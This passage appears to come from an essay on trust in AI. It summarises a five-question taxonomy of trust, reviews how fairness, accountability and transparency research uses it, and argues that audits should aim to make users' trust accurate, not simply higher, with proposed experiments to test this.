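In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) argue that researchers use the word "trust" for many different relationships without noticing. They derived five questions, each with three possible answers, from 78 texts.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who trusts? | A user; a "subject", whom the system affects; a "controller", who develops, buys, monitors or regulates it |
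| In what? | The technology; the organisation behind it; structures such as laws and sanctions |
| On what basis? | Understanding; social relationships; emotion |
| With what aim? | To gain, maintain or restore trust |
| Why does it matter? | For better decisions; for adoption and other benefits; for its own sake |

This gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Knowles and colleagues find three whose parts fit together well. Transparency helps users decide when to follow a system. Visible attention to fairness helps organisations win over the people their systems affect, which increases uptake. Accountability gives people structures they can rely on when they can't judge a system themselves, which reduces harm. The account is formal only in that it classifies, and it does not predict how much trust a better log or a stricter law would create.

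Knowles and colleagues then applied the scheme to 57 papers from the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The papers on transparency mostly fitted the scheme. Of the 23 on fairness, 10 were about trust in the technology. Knowles and colleagues find this odd when the person trusting is a subject, because subjects often can't see the system at all. Accountability had the fewest papers, and they contained surprisingly little about whether regulators trust a system or about trust in structures.

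The behavioural tests work for users like Ann and Ben, who can reject an answer, but not for a warehouse packer, who in this scheme is a subject and gets no advice from the robots. Her trust can still be accurate or inaccurate, but it is mainly a belief about whether the company maintains its robots and whether an inspector would notice if it didn't. Trained overseers are tested on whether they detect errors, but hardly anyone tests what the packers believe.

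### Should audits raise trust or make it accurate?

Some people expect audits to raise trust, because useful systems do no good if nobody adopts them. In Erlei and colleagues' study, fully informed participants lost money by refusing good systems, and a credible certificate might have helped them. In the experiments on labels, certification often increased people's intention to use AI. This is presumably much of the appeal for companies that pay for audits.

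A rise in trust is a seriously flawed measure of a scheme's success. By that measure, Pfeuffer's random labels would count as a success, and so would the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested, which made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Knowles and colleagues report that some researchers worry audits may create unwarranted trust, partly because a good score on a statistical measure of fairness can discourage people from looking into deeper inequalities. Some of the work they reviewed argues that distrust is the most appropriate attitude to AI until its makers deal with the harms.

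Audits are better aimed at making trust accurate than at raising it. The strongest case for raising trust is when people avoid a system that works well, and making their trust more accurate will raise it anyway. If people follow a bad system, a successful audit report will lower their trust. The finding that disclosing systems' accuracy improved people's choice of system without making them delegate more also supports this aim, since a measure of total trust would have missed the benefit.

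This aim has drawbacks. People may dislike interfaces that make them check, and a supplier may not want to pay for a report that makes customers more sceptical. Accuracy is also harder to measure, because someone has to know the right answers. A passenger in a driverless taxi only decides whether to ride, and gets no series of right and wrong suggestions to judge.

An auditor could ask passengers in self-driving cars how many injuries they would expect in a million miles, and compare their estimates with the crash record. For a system that gives advice, the auditor could show the audit report to a randomly chosen half of its users, then give all users the same 100 cases with known answers. If those who read the report follow more of the system's correct advice and less of its incorrect advice than the other users do, the report has helped them judge when to trust the system. If they follow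 more of both, the report has mainly made them more willing to follow advice whether or not it is correct, which can happen even if everything in the report is true.
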